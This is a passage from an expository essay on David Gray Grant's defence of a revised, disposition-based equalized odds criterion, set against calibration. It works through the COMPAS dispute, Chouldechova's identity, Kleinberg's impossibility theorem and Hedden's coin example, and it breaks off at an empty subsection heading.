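# David Gray Grant on equalized odds and the conflict between statistical fairness criteria

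## The COMPAS dispute and why the fairness criteria conflict

David Gray Grant is a philosopher at the University of Florida who works on the ethics of technology. In "Equalized Odds is a Requirement of Algorithmic Fairness", a 2023 article in the journal *Synthese*, Grant argues that a fair way of making decisions about people must satisfy a version of equalized odds, a statistical test of whether mistakes affect members of different groups equally often.

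Philosophers and computer scientists call such tests statistical criteria of fairness. Each one compares an algorithm's predictions with what actually happened and requires some figure to be the same for every group. An outsider can apply them without looking inside the algorithm, which is often a trade secret. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven of them. Several seem like common sense individually, but no realistic algorithm can meet them all. Researchers on test bias had seen the problem decades earlier. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, quotes a 1976 paper in which Hunter and Schmidt wrote that two such definitions "almost invariably conflict". The conflict became widely known only in 2016, through a dispute over COMPAS, an American risk assessment tool.

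### What ProPublica measured and how its critics answered

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The company Northpointe, since renamed Equivant, sells it to jurisdictions across the United States, where officials use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It draws on 137 items about a defendant, such as prior arrests, employment, housing and the criminal record of friends and family, and gives a score from 1 to 10 for the risk that the defendant will offend again. Race is not an input. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in 2016 that the company does not disclose how it calculates the scores.

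ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters kept the people scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and counted as a recidivist anyone with a new arrest within two years. To analyze errors, they used 7,214 people with a full two years of records and treated every score of 5 or above as a prediction of reoffending. The counts for black and white defendants are below. Each group's base rate, the share who were rearrested, can be calculated from them.

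| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not rearrested, labelled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, labelled higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, labelled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, labelled higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

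Among people who were not rearrested, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among people who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have been labeled low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

Northpointe answered in a paper by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan. They mainly argued that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both races, as the last row of the table shows, and that this was the right test. They also complained that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates and had inflated the false positive rate by grouping medium scores with high ones. The complaint about medium scores fails. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cites Northpointe's own user guide, which says that supervision agencies are interested in medium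 scores as well as high ones. It adds that the disparity grows when only high scores count, with black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as their white counterparts to get the label.

The same response contains a mistake. ProPublica had calculated likelihood ratios, the share of rearrested people who got the higher-risk label divided by the share of other people who got it. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants, and ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. But in its own table, 59% of white defendants with the higher-risk label were rearrested, compared with 63% of black defendants with it. A likelihood ratio measures how far the label raises the odds of rearrest above the group's overall odds, and those overall odds were higher for black defendants.

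A second reply came from three criminal-justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They objected that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people already under supervision after a conviction, and that ProPublica had turned the tool's probability estimates into yes-or-no predictions. They then applied the usual standard from educational and psychological testing, that a given score should go with the same outcome in each group. In a sample of 5,278 black and white defendants, 29% of the white and 35% of the black defendants in the low-risk category were rearrested. The figures were 53% and 56% in the medium category, and 73% and 75% in the high one. The score also ranked people about equally well in both groups. In each group, there was about a 70% chance that a randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested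 had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who was not. Flores and colleagues found no evidence of racial bias in the predictions. Because the black rearrest rate is a little higher in all three categories, any miscalibration slightly favours black defendants, if arrests are taken at face value. But arrest is only a proxy for crime, and if the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the comparison makes the tool look fairer to black defendants than it is.

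ProPublica's two-year dataset also includes too many recidivists. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) traced this to an error in how ProPublica assembled the data and corrected the overall recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The base rates and predictive values in the table are therefore only approximate. The error rates barely change, because each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not, and including too many recidivists changes the size of the first group more than the share of it that the tool misclassified. ProPublica's central finding still holds after the correction.

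So both sides had their sums roughly right. They had measured different things.

### Three criteria and their denominators

A positive is a person who has the feature that the label is meant to pick out. Here, that is someone who reoffends, which all these studies measure by rearrest. A false positive is a person without the feature whom the tool labels as having it, and a false negative is a person with the feature whom the tool labels as lacking it. TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in a group.

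Equalized odds in its standard form requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The false positive rate, FP/(FP + TN), is the share of actual negatives whom the tool labels positive. The false negative rate, FN/(FN + TP), is the share of actual positives whom it labels negative. ProPublica used this test. Northpointe used predictive parity, which requires every group to have the same positive predictive value, TP/(TP + FP), the share of people labelled positive who are actually positive. Calibration within groups applies to scores rather than yes-or-no labels. It requires that in every group, the share of people with a given risk score who are positive equals that score. If the tool gives a set of people a risk of 0.7, then 70% of the black people in the set and 70% of the white people in it should turn out to be positive.

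The false positive rate and the positive predictive value both involve the number of false positives, as Long points out, but as shares of different totals. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who are actually negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mistakenly defines it as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait out of all those predicted to have it. That quantity is FP/(FP + TP), or one minus the positive predictive value. With ProPublica's counts it is 37% for black defendants and 41% for white defendants, so the encyclopedia's definition would slightly reverse the disparity that started the dispute.

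A calibrated score can also violate predictive parity, though this conflict is less dramatic. A label covers a range of scores. If one group's members cluster near the bottom of that range and another's near the top, the label will be less reliable for the first group, even when each score corresponds to the same probability of reoffending in both. The 2016 version of Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* took predictive parity to follow from calibration, but the 2017 version states that it does not. A difference in how scores were distributed may explain part of the gap between 63% and 59% in Broward County, where white defendants' scores clustered towards the low end.

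A weaker notion of calibration requires only that each score go with the same share of positives in every group, whatever that share is. The evidence about COMPAS concerns this weaker notion, since a COMPAS score of 8 was never meant to be read as a probability of 80%. The difference between the two notions is minor, because relabeling each score with the rearrest rate of the people who receive it makes a weakly calibrated score calibrated in the stronger sense.

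There is a case for each of the three criteria. If a score of 0.7 meant a real risk of 60% in one group and 80% in another, a judge who knew this would have good reason to read the score differently depending on the defendant's race. Calibration removes that reason. The case for equal error rates is that unequal ones can lead to unwarranted extra punishment for one group. Chouldechova shows that if a higher-risk label adds a year to a sentence, the average difference in punishment between black and white defendants who would not have reoffended is one year multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, this is about eleven weeks.

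### Why equal predictive values bring unequal error rates

Chouldechova found that the quantities in the dispute are tied together by a single equation. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR, FNR and PPV for the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value. The group contains pN positives, and the tool catches all of them except the false negatives, so

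TP = pN × (1 − FNR).

Of the people labelled positive, a share PPV are true positives and a share 1 − PPV are false ones, so

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The false positive rate is FP divided by the number of actual negatives, (1 − p)N. Put the first two lines into this fraction and N cancels:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This equation follows from the definitions of the rates, so it assumes nothing about how the tool works and holds for a human judge as much as for an algorithm. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both, and the false positive rates must differ in proportion to p/(1 − p), the odds that a member of the group is positive.

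Two groups of 100 people make this concrete. Group A has 60 positives and group B has 20.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual positives | 60 | 20 |
| Labelled positive | 60 | 20 |
| of whom correctly | 48 | 16 |
| of whom wrongly | 12 | 4 |
| Positives missed | 12 | 4 |
| Actual negatives | 40 | 80 |
| Positive predictive value | 48/60 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False negative rate | 12/60 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% |
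| False positive rate | 12/40 = 30% | 4/80 = 5% |

The label is correct equally often in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of positives in each. But a negative member of group A is six times as likely as a negative member of group B to be given the label wrongly. This is because group A has more labeled people, and so more mistakes among them, and because it has fewer negatives, so those mistakes affect a larger share of them.

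Suppose someone equalizes the error rates by raising group B's false positive rate to 30% and leaving its false negative rate unchanged. The tool then wrongly labels 24 of the 80 negatives in group B. Adding the 16 true positives brings the number of people labeled to 40, so the group's positive predictive value falls to 40%, half of group A's.

The COMPAS figures fit the same pattern. The odds of rearrest were about 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If the white defendants had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as the black defendants, the equation would give them a false positive rate of 27.5%, 17 points below the black rate. The actual gap was 21 points. Applying the white defendants' values to the black defendants instead gives a gap of 15 points. Either way, the difference in base rates would produce most of the disparity that ProPublica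 reported even if the tool's label were equally reliable and equally sensitive for both races. This does not prove that the disparity is harmless, but it means that one cannot infer from the disparity alone that Northpointe's tool handled the two races differently.

The equation still allows an imperfect tool to satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds, whatever the base rates, if it never labels a negative person positive. PPV is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, so the tool could miss 20% of the positives in each group and still meet both criteria. Calibration rules this out when base rates differ, because it also applies to the people without the label. In the example, 12 of the 52 unlabelled members of group A would be positive (23%) but only 4 of the 84 in group B (5%), so a low-risk label would mean different things in the two groups.

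### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for scores between 0 and 1. Since a score is not simply right or wrong, they replaced the two error rates with average scores. Balance for the negative class requires people who are actually negative to have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the positive class requires the same for people who are actually positive. When the only scores are 0 and 1, these conditions reduce to equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. They showed that a scoring method can satisfy both balance conditions and calibration within groups only if the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly.

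If scores are calibrated within a group, the group's scores add up to its number of positives. For example, if 50 members receive the score 0.7, their scores add up to 35, and by calibration 35 of them are positive. The two totals match at every other score too, so they match for the whole group.

Now let y be the average score of positives and x the average score of negatives. By the balance conditions each is the same in both groups. In a group with base rate p, the average score over everyone is (1 − p)x + py, and by the first step this must equal p. Rearranged,

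x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

The equation is x = 1.5 × (1 − y) for group A and x = 0.25 × (1 − y) for group B. Both can hold only if 1 − y is zero, so y = 1 and x = 0. Every positive person then has a score of 1 and every negative person a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. When the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have many solutions. The simplest gives everybody the base rate as a score, which satisfies all three conditions but doesn't help a judge distinguish between individuals.

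Kleinberg and colleagues' result applies however the scores are produced. It covers methods that use group membership and methods that ignore it, even those that use the exact share of positives among people with any given set of characteristics. Better engineering therefore cannot remove the conflict, except to the extent that better data make prediction nearly perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

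*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) summarises a 2023 empirical study which found that tolerating small violations can make it feasible to satisfy several criteria approximately, more so as the model's predictions improve. This agrees with the theorem, since a better model is closer to perfect prediction, one of the theorem's two exceptions. The finding helps little with COMPAS, because the base rates were twelve points apart and, given one person who was rearrested and one who wasn't, the score ranked the rearrested person higher only about 70% of the time.

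Calibration is a property of scores, which a court or a bank must then turn into decisions. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* notes a 2020 result by Reich and Vijaykumar, who showed that both criteria can be met if calibration is imposed on the scores and equal error rates on the decisions. Chouldechova's equation still holds for the decisions, however. If the groups have equal error rates but different base rates, then, unless there are no false positives, a positive decision is right more often in the group with the higher base rate, so the decisions violate predictive parity even though the score is calibrated.

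Weakening calibration does not do much to avoid the conflict either. The proof above uses calibration only to fix the total of each group's scores, so one might expect a weaker condition to conflict with equalized odds too. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) confirmed this for base rate tracking in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*. Base rate tracking, a criterion due to Eva, requires differences between the groups' average scores to mirror the differences between their base rates. It is strictly weaker than calibration but still incompatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the study of such conflicts from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist of them.

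### Trade-off or mistaken criterion

Many readers of these theorems have concluded that fairness has competing requirements that can only be traded off against each other. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest something similar when they remark that almost any assignment of risk scores is open to natural complaints of bias, although they decline to recommend one criterion over another. Researchers have since proposed many technical ways to balance the criteria. But if fairness requires both equal error rates and calibration, then, as Long observes, anyone who makes predictions about groups with different base rates faces a moral dilemma, and groups almost always have different base rates. Even a careful and well-meaning doctor or bank would then be unfair to someone every day.

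The alternative is to argue that at least one criterion on the list is not a requirement of fairness. An impossibility theorem shows that certain equations have no common solution, but a moral argument is needed to show that each equation expresses something people are owed. The maxim that like cases should be treated alike does not supply that argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it fits both sides of the COMPAS dispute, depending on whether people count as alike because they went on to behave in the same way or because they have the same score. Some critics, including Green and Hu, go further and doubt that a conflict between statistical criteria makes fairness impossible.

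Philosophers who take the second way have mostly given up equalized odds. Long argues that equal false positive rates do not track anything about fairness, and Hedden argues that calibration is the only one of the eleven criteria that might be a genuine requirement. Grant instead keeps equalized odds, but in a revised form that counts errors against a different standard from the one ProPublica used. Grant accepts that the revised criterion and calibration are still normally incompatible when base rates differ. Anyone who holds that fairness requires the revised criterion, and that fairness never requires the impossible, therefore has to explain why fairness does not always require calibration.

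## Grant's revised version of equalized odds

ProPublica checked each label against what the defendant later did. Grant instead checks it against whether the defendant, at the time of the decision, qualified for the treatment being decided on. A defendant qualifies for release before trial, for example, if their risk of reoffending is low enough.

Revised equalized odds requires that qualified people in each group run the same risk of wrongly losing out, and that unqualified people in each group have the same chance of wrongly benefiting. Grant claims that this is a necessary condition of procedural fairness, the fairness of how an institution makes decisions. A procedure that meets the condition may still be unfair for some other reason.

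Grant is right not to claim more, because an institution can reach equal error rates by bad means. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, describes cases from Long and others in which someone makes a risk score less accurate for a protected group until the false positive rates match. This exposes new people to mistakes without helping anyone the tool already treated badly. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, in *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, draw attention to a fuller ideal of equal opportunity, which requires that everybody had a sufficient chance to become qualified, and we cannot tell from error rates whether they did.

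### Decision procedures and their errors

Most statistical criteria apply to an algorithm's predictions, regardless of how people use them. Grant's criterion applies to a decision procedure, which includes how officials collect information about a person and what they do with the result. The same scores can therefore be part of a fair procedure or an unfair one. A higher false positive rate for black defendants seems unfair to them if a high-risk label leads to jail, but not if it leads to helpful services. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to Grant and the legal scholar Sandra Mayson.

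Grant also considers predictions about poor claimants that only researchers see. Some philosophers hold that one can wrong people simply by believing certain things about them. Grant replies that whether anyone believes an algorithm's predictions is not a feature of the algorithm. Deborah Hellman, a law professor, had made a similar distinction in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), arguing that equal predictive accuracy bears on what a judge should believe about a person, whereas questions of fairness usually concern action. Lazar and Stone disagree in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), arguing that predictive models are subject to their own norms of justice. Grant's criterion could still hold if they are right, since a norm for models does not rule out a further one for decisions.

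The idea of a procedure comes from John Rawls, the American political philosopher. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguishes procedures by whether there is a correct result independent of the procedure, and whether the procedure is sure to reach it. A fair lottery has no correct winner other than whoever wins. When people want equal slices of a cake, having the person who cuts it choose last reliably produces them. The correct result of a criminal trial is to convict the defendant if and only if they are guilty, but no set of rules guarantees this. Rawls calls this imperfect procedural justice.

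Risk assessment works like the trial. Grant assumes for the sake of argument that courts may detain people before trial because of their risk of reoffending, so the correct result is to detain those whose risk is high enough and release the rest. Any real court will make mistakes, and a standard of fairness has to address who bears them. The general principle of *fair equality of chances* requires that people who are equal in whatever justifies an advantage have equal expectations of getting it, regardless of their group. This principle yields equalized odds if a person's true label is what justifies the advantage, but it yields equal predictive values if the decision is treated as the justification and the true label as the advantage. So the principle cannot settle the dispute without a view about what justifies the treatment, and Grant holds that qualification does.

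Grant cites Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil, who had already proposed a principle of this kind for criminal trials. Under their principle, innocent defendants should face no higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants on the same or comparably serious charges. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) has since developed a version for algorithms that uses causal relations to define when such risks are fairly distributed.

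### What the revision changes

Grant treats whether a person is qualified as a determinate fact at the time of the decision, and how the procedure will classify that person as a matter of objective chance. An objective chance is a probability that does not depend on anyone's evidence or opinion. The classification is a matter of chance even when an algorithm always gives the same output for the same input, because a clerk may mistype an answer, a record may be missing or the hardware may fail.

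Take the low-risk members of a group, n of them, and let c₁ be the chance that the procedure labels the first of them high risk, c₂ the chance that it does so to the second, and so on. The group's false positive rate is then

FPR = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)/n.

The false negative rate is the average chance that the procedure labels a high-risk member low risk. If a group has 80 low-risk members and the procedure has a 5% chance of mislabelling each of them, the false positive rate is 5%, even if the procedure mislabels two or seven of them on a given occasion.

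Comparing chances has an advantage over counting actual mistakes. Fleisher imagines a college that assesses white applicants accurately and picks Black applicants at random, but by luck picks Black students who graduate at about the same rate as the white ones. Someone counting the results may find nothing wrong. On Grant's reading, this luck doesn't matter, because a well-qualified Black applicant had no better chance of admission than a badly qualified one.

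The formula also shows that Grant's criterion is limited to group averages, so one low-risk person may be almost certain to get the wrong label while another is almost certain to get the right one. That difference would violate Di Bello and O'Neil's principle, which compares innocent defendants individually, but Grant's criterion is violated only if the averages differ between groups.

Grant also distinguishes two kinds of qualification. A categorical qualification is a fact that either holds or does not, such as whether a defendant committed the crime. A dispositional qualification is a tendency or chance, such as a low chance of reoffending.

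Souverain and Égré (2024), in *Fairness Interventions in Classification*, study a categorical case. Their models use American census data from 1994 to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the test data, 15% of people aged 17 to 29 earned that much, against 65% of people aged 29 to 37. Their corrected model correctly identified 89% of the younger high earners and 88% of the older ones, and wrongly labelled 3% of the younger lower earners and 4% of the older ones as high earners. Younger people were still much less likely to get the high-earner label, 16% against 59%, but among people on the same side of the $50,000 line, age made almost no difference. Souverain and Égré argue that a young applicant who suspects unfairness should ask how an older applicant with the same income would fare, not how an average older applicant would. They also warn that labels such as "good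 risk" record somebody's judgement. If past loan officers underrated women, a model with equal error rates will reproduce their mistakes. The warning applies to any use of Grant's criterion in practice, because the criterion defines errors by whether a person really is qualified, and official records may be wrong about that.

When qualifications are dispositional, Grant's revision departs from ProPublica's method. Grant quotes the bank robber Willie Sutton, who wrote that he loved robbing banks so much that within a week or two he would be looking for the next job. Suppose a court labels someone like Sutton high risk, and then a broken leg keeps him away from banks for two years. ProPublica's method would count the label as a false positive. But the label was correct, because his risk was high on the day of the hearing, and the later injury doesn't change that. Similarly, someone with a 10%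 chance of reoffending who does reoffend still had a low risk of doing so, and a court that labeled them low risk made no mistake about the risk.

A constructed example shows how much this matters. Groups A and B have 100 members each. The chance of reoffending is 80% for 60 members of group A and 20 members of group B, and 10% for everyone else. A court knows each person's chance and labels everyone above 50% high risk. The table assumes that people in both groups reoffend at exactly these rates.

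| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled high risk | 60 | 20 |
| of whom reoffend | 48 | 16 |
| of whom do not | 12 | 4 |
| Labelled low risk | 40 | 80 |
| of whom reoffend | 4 | 8 |
| of whom do not | 36 | 72 |
| False positive rate, by outcome | 12/48 = 25% | 4/76 = 5.3% |
| False negative rate, by outcome | 4/52 = 7.7% | 8/24 = 33.3% |
| False positive rate, by disposition | 0/40 = 0% | 0/80 = 0% |
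| False negative rate, by disposition | 0/60 = 0% | 0/20 = 0% |

The court looks badly biased against group A if its errors are counted by outcomes. Yet it applied the same cut-off to everyone and estimated everyone's risk correctly. The disparity arises because more people in group A have an 80% chance of reoffending, and one in five of them doesn't reoffend. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) reports the common complaint that equalized odds depends on the shape of a population's risk distribution, which presumably has nothing to do with fairness. The complaint is sound against the standard version, but it doesn't apply to the revised version in this case, since the revised error rates are zero in both groups even though the base rates differ.

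The example assumes that the court estimates chances perfectly and that the right threshold is 50%. Grant sets aside the question of which facts make a threshold appropriate, but the answer matters in practice. If the right threshold were 5%, everyone in both groups would be high risk, and the court would have wrongly released 120 people.

### Evidentiary unfairness

Real courts have to infer a person's risk from evidence such as work history, address and past arrests. Even if nobody is prejudiced and the evidence is accurate, qualified people's circumstances can produce evidence that they are unqualified. Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains his point, living in a poor neighbourhood predicts both reoffending and defaulting on loans, so poor people who would neither reoffend nor default have trouble showing that they differ from their neighbours.

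Grant thinks this falls mostly on marginalized people because marginalization itself tends to produce such evidence. The COMPAS user manual describes some of the tool's risk factors as measures of a person's legitimate economic opportunity. A person with few opportunities scores badly on them whether or not they are likely to commit a crime. Employers who look at the prestige of an applicant's university, and lenders who look at wealth, create the same problem for able applicants and reliable borrowers from poor families.

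Suppose that the court in the example cannot see anyone's chance of reoffending and labels everyone without steady work high risk. All the people with an 80% chance of reoffending lack steady work. So do 20 of the 40 low-risk people in group A, where jobs are scarce, and 10 of the 80 in group B. The revised false positive rate is now 50% in group A and 12.5% in group B. A low-risk member of group A is four times as likely as a low-risk member of group B to be mislabeled, even though the court asked both the same question and both answered truthfully. This procedure violates the revised criterion, while the earlier one did not. Evidence can also make a high-risk person look low risk, for example when someone from a comfortable background has a good job and a good address.

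Replacing the algorithm with a person does not by itself solve this, since a judge who reads the same file sees the same misleading evidence. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue in *Proceed with Caution* that under structural injustice an algorithm alone cannot meet a necessary condition of procedural justice, because its model of which cases are relevantly similar is too crude, and that only human deliberation can make up for this. A judge who asks why a defendant has no job may learn something that a questionnaire leaves out. But whether judges do this well enough to reduce the difference in errors is an empirical question, and Grant's criterion applies to them as well as to software.

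### Chances that nobody can observe

Nobody can observe an objective chance or determine it from outcomes. In the second version of the example, 80 members of group A receive the high-risk label and 50 of them reoffend. These figures fit the story above, in which the court wrongly labelled 20 low-risk people. But they would fit equally well if each of the 80 had a 62.5% chance of reoffending, in which case the court labelled all of them correctly. In group B, 17 of the 30 people with the label (57%) reoffend, so the court may have made no mistakes there either. An auditor with data like ProPublica's could not tell whether the procedure meets the revised criterion.

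Grant accepts that if equalized odds is a requirement, procedural fairness is not perfectly accessible to us, because the requirement depends on facts outside the decision-maker's evidence. Other requirements also depend on such facts. Nobody knows exactly how often courts convict innocent people, but it would be strange to conclude that the risk of wrongful conviction has no bearing on whether trials are fair. Grant also compares the position with the philosopher Holly Smith's argument that moral theories which make duty depend on an agent's own beliefs cannot explain the duty to gather evidence before acting. Similarly, if a court only had to be fair relative to the evidence it had, fairness would give it no reason to look for better evidence.

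A drawback of the revised criterion is that outsiders cannot apply it with court records alone. Grant thinks a disparity like the one ProPublica found is at most evidence of unfairness, and fairly weak evidence, since the example had a large disparity in outcomes even when the court made no errors. Fleisher thinks that violating any statistical criterion gives only a defeasible reason to think a system unfair, and that the strength of this reason depends on what people know about the case. Grant could agree about the standard criterion but holds that the revised one states a real requirement.

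A deeper worry is that Grant's criterion relies on each person's chance of reoffending, and a person may not have a single such chance. Any defendant belongs to many groups, such as men, people under 25 and people with a steady job, and each group has its own rate of reoffending. The reference class problem, as philosophers call it, is the question of which rate gives the individual's probability. Hu argues that this problem arises in every attempt to connect group statistics with fairness to individuals, and cites the philosopher Alan Hájek for the view that it arises for every theory of probability meant to guide decisions. Narrowing the group doesn't solve the problem, because with enough detail each person is alone in a group whose rate is either 0% or 100%. If those were the real chances, everyone who reoffended would have been high risk and everyone else low risk, so Grant's criterion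 would count errors exactly as ProPublica did.

The revision therefore needs chances that lie between 0 and 1 even for people about whom there is always more to know. Grant calls the nature of such chances a vexed issue and leaves it open, but he points out that medicine relies on such probabilities all the time and that several theories allow for them. Christian List and Marcus Pivato, for instance, argue that real chances can exist at the level at which we describe people and their behaviour, even if the underlying physics is deterministic. Some such theory may well be true, but the choice of level could change who counts as low risk, so the revised criterion has no definite content until someone chooses a level and defends that choice.

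### Why the criterion should matter at all

Grant supports the criterion with judgments about cases. He says that a full defence would also have to explain why fairness requires it, which he does not attempt in the article. He does mention that the judgments support equalized odds most strongly when the group that suffers the errors is also the more marginalized one. The criterion, however, makes errors just as objectionable when they fall on a privileged group.

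For a possible explanation, Grant refers to the philosopher Clinton Castro's 2019 work on risk assessment in criminal justice. Castro tried to explain what is wrong with risk assessment tools whose judgments about defendants are well supported by evidence but reproduce past discrimination and work against marginalized groups. The explanation must not condemn every statistical inference about a person, since many are harmless. Grant describes Castro's answer as one possible argument for equalized odds in the special case of recidivism prediction, and lists Castro among those who think the right risk threshold may differ between individuals.

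A variable threshold would help with the puzzle, because a prediction can be reasonable to believe and still be too weak to justify jailing someone, especially someone whom a mistaken detention would harm unusually badly. It would also explain why errors against marginalized people seem worse, if such errors tend to harm them more. But moving the threshold changes who counts as qualified without explaining why qualified people in different groups should run the same risk of a mistake, as equalized odds requires.

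Castro has since turned against equal false positive rates, arguing in *Just Machines* (2022) that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. In one of Castro's cases, which Fleisher retells, counsellors are scarce, so officials give vouchers for free anger management counselling to defendants whom a calibrated but imperfect tool labels as likely to commit violent offences on bail. Men commit many more such offences than women, so the tool gives more false positives among men. Castro and Fleisher both find this perfectly fair.

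The case still arises when we move from outcomes to dispositions, because an imperfect tool will probably also mislabel a larger share of the men who really are low risk. But when fewer women than men are dangerous, a calibrated tool will usually miss a larger share of the dangerous women, who qualify for help they do not get. Those women can plausibly complain of unfairness, and Grant's criterion captures their complaint. It is much harder to see what is unfair about some harmless men receiving vouchers they do not need, unless those vouchers would otherwise have gone to the women the tool missed. The case therefore supports Grant's requirement of equal error rates among people who qualify for a benefit, but casts doubt on his requirement of equal error rates among people who do not.

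## The case for calibration and Grant's replies

Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that perfectly fair predictions can violate equalized odds. To prove that fairness does not require equal error rates, Hedden needs only one fair case in which the rates differ. People disagree about whether any real algorithm is fair, so Hedden uses an example with coins instead.

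### Coins in two rooms

Everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins are weighted differently, and each has a label with its true chance of landing heads. A second random draw assigns each person to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the number on the label as the person's score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. No other method can be expected to do better or even as well, and it makes no use of the room assignments.

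Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels indicate.

| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted heads | 12 | 10 |
| of whom land heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted tails | 8 | 10 |
| of whom land heads | 1 | 4 |
| Base rate of heads | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
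| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Average score, coins that land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, coins that land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The method violates ten of Hedden's eleven criteria at once. It necessarily satisfies the other, calibration, because each score is the chance of heads. The violations don't depend on unequal base rates, the usual source of conflict between the criteria. Hedden adds that if the method is perfectly fair, then violating the ten criteria isn't even slightly unfair.

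Hedden answers the objection that nothing is at stake in these predictions by supposing that we attach prizes and penalties to them. Luck would then play a large part in how people fare, but nobody would be treated worse because of their room. The argument also works without coins. If an algorithm's scores match each person's probability of defaulting on a loan, and we sort the borrowers into two rooms at random, the error rates may well differ between the rooms, but the algorithm isn't unfair to anyone because of their room. This is true however unjust the history behind the data.

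Grant's reply depends on what it means to be a heads person. Hedden classifies people by how their coins land. If being a heads person is instead a disposition, namely having a coin that is more likely than not to land heads, then room A has 12 heads people and room B has 10, and the method identifies all of them. Both revised error rates are then zero in both rooms. Grant argues the same way about the bank robber with the broken leg, and the argument answers the coin case as Hedden describes it.

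The problem returns if the coins have already landed, under covers, and the prizes depend on which side is up. Being a heads person is then a categorical matter. Grant considers a categorical version and replies that nobody could construct a parallel case, because the objective chances would all be 0% or 100%. That is true of the chances, but the labels are still good evidence, since a coin labelled 0.75 has probably landed heads. Reading the labels is still the best method available. Every figure in the table stays the same, but the mistakes now count as mistakes by Grant's own standard. Hedden says explicitly that the argument covers facts that are not chancy. So Grant has to hold either that the method is unfair to people in room B or that the criterion does not apply to rooms.

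The revised criterion can detect when labels are less reliable in one room. Suppose the coins have not yet been tossed, and a printing fault in room B has swapped 0.6 and 0.4 on one label in five. The method now misclassifies 20% of both the heads people and the tails people in room B, counted by disposition, and nobody in room A. Someone could restore calibration without changing any predictions by reading the two labels in room B as 0.56 and 0.44, the actual rates of heads among the people who hold them. One person in five in room B would still get the wrong result because of a fault that affects only their room. If the rooms were races, most people would call this unfair. That judgment is compatible with Hedden's view that calibration is at most necessary for fairness and probably not sufficient.

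But people entered the rooms by lot, not by race, so before the draw everyone had the same risk of getting the bad labels. If nobody could have printed better labels, the people in room B seem unlucky rather than wronged, much like patients whom a hospital randomly assigns to the older of its two scanners. Grant's criterion compares people's chances at the time of the decision, after the draw, so it is violated whether people entered room B by lot or by race. The random draw therefore seems to remove the unfairness even though the criterion is still violated.

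### Clear cases and borderline cases

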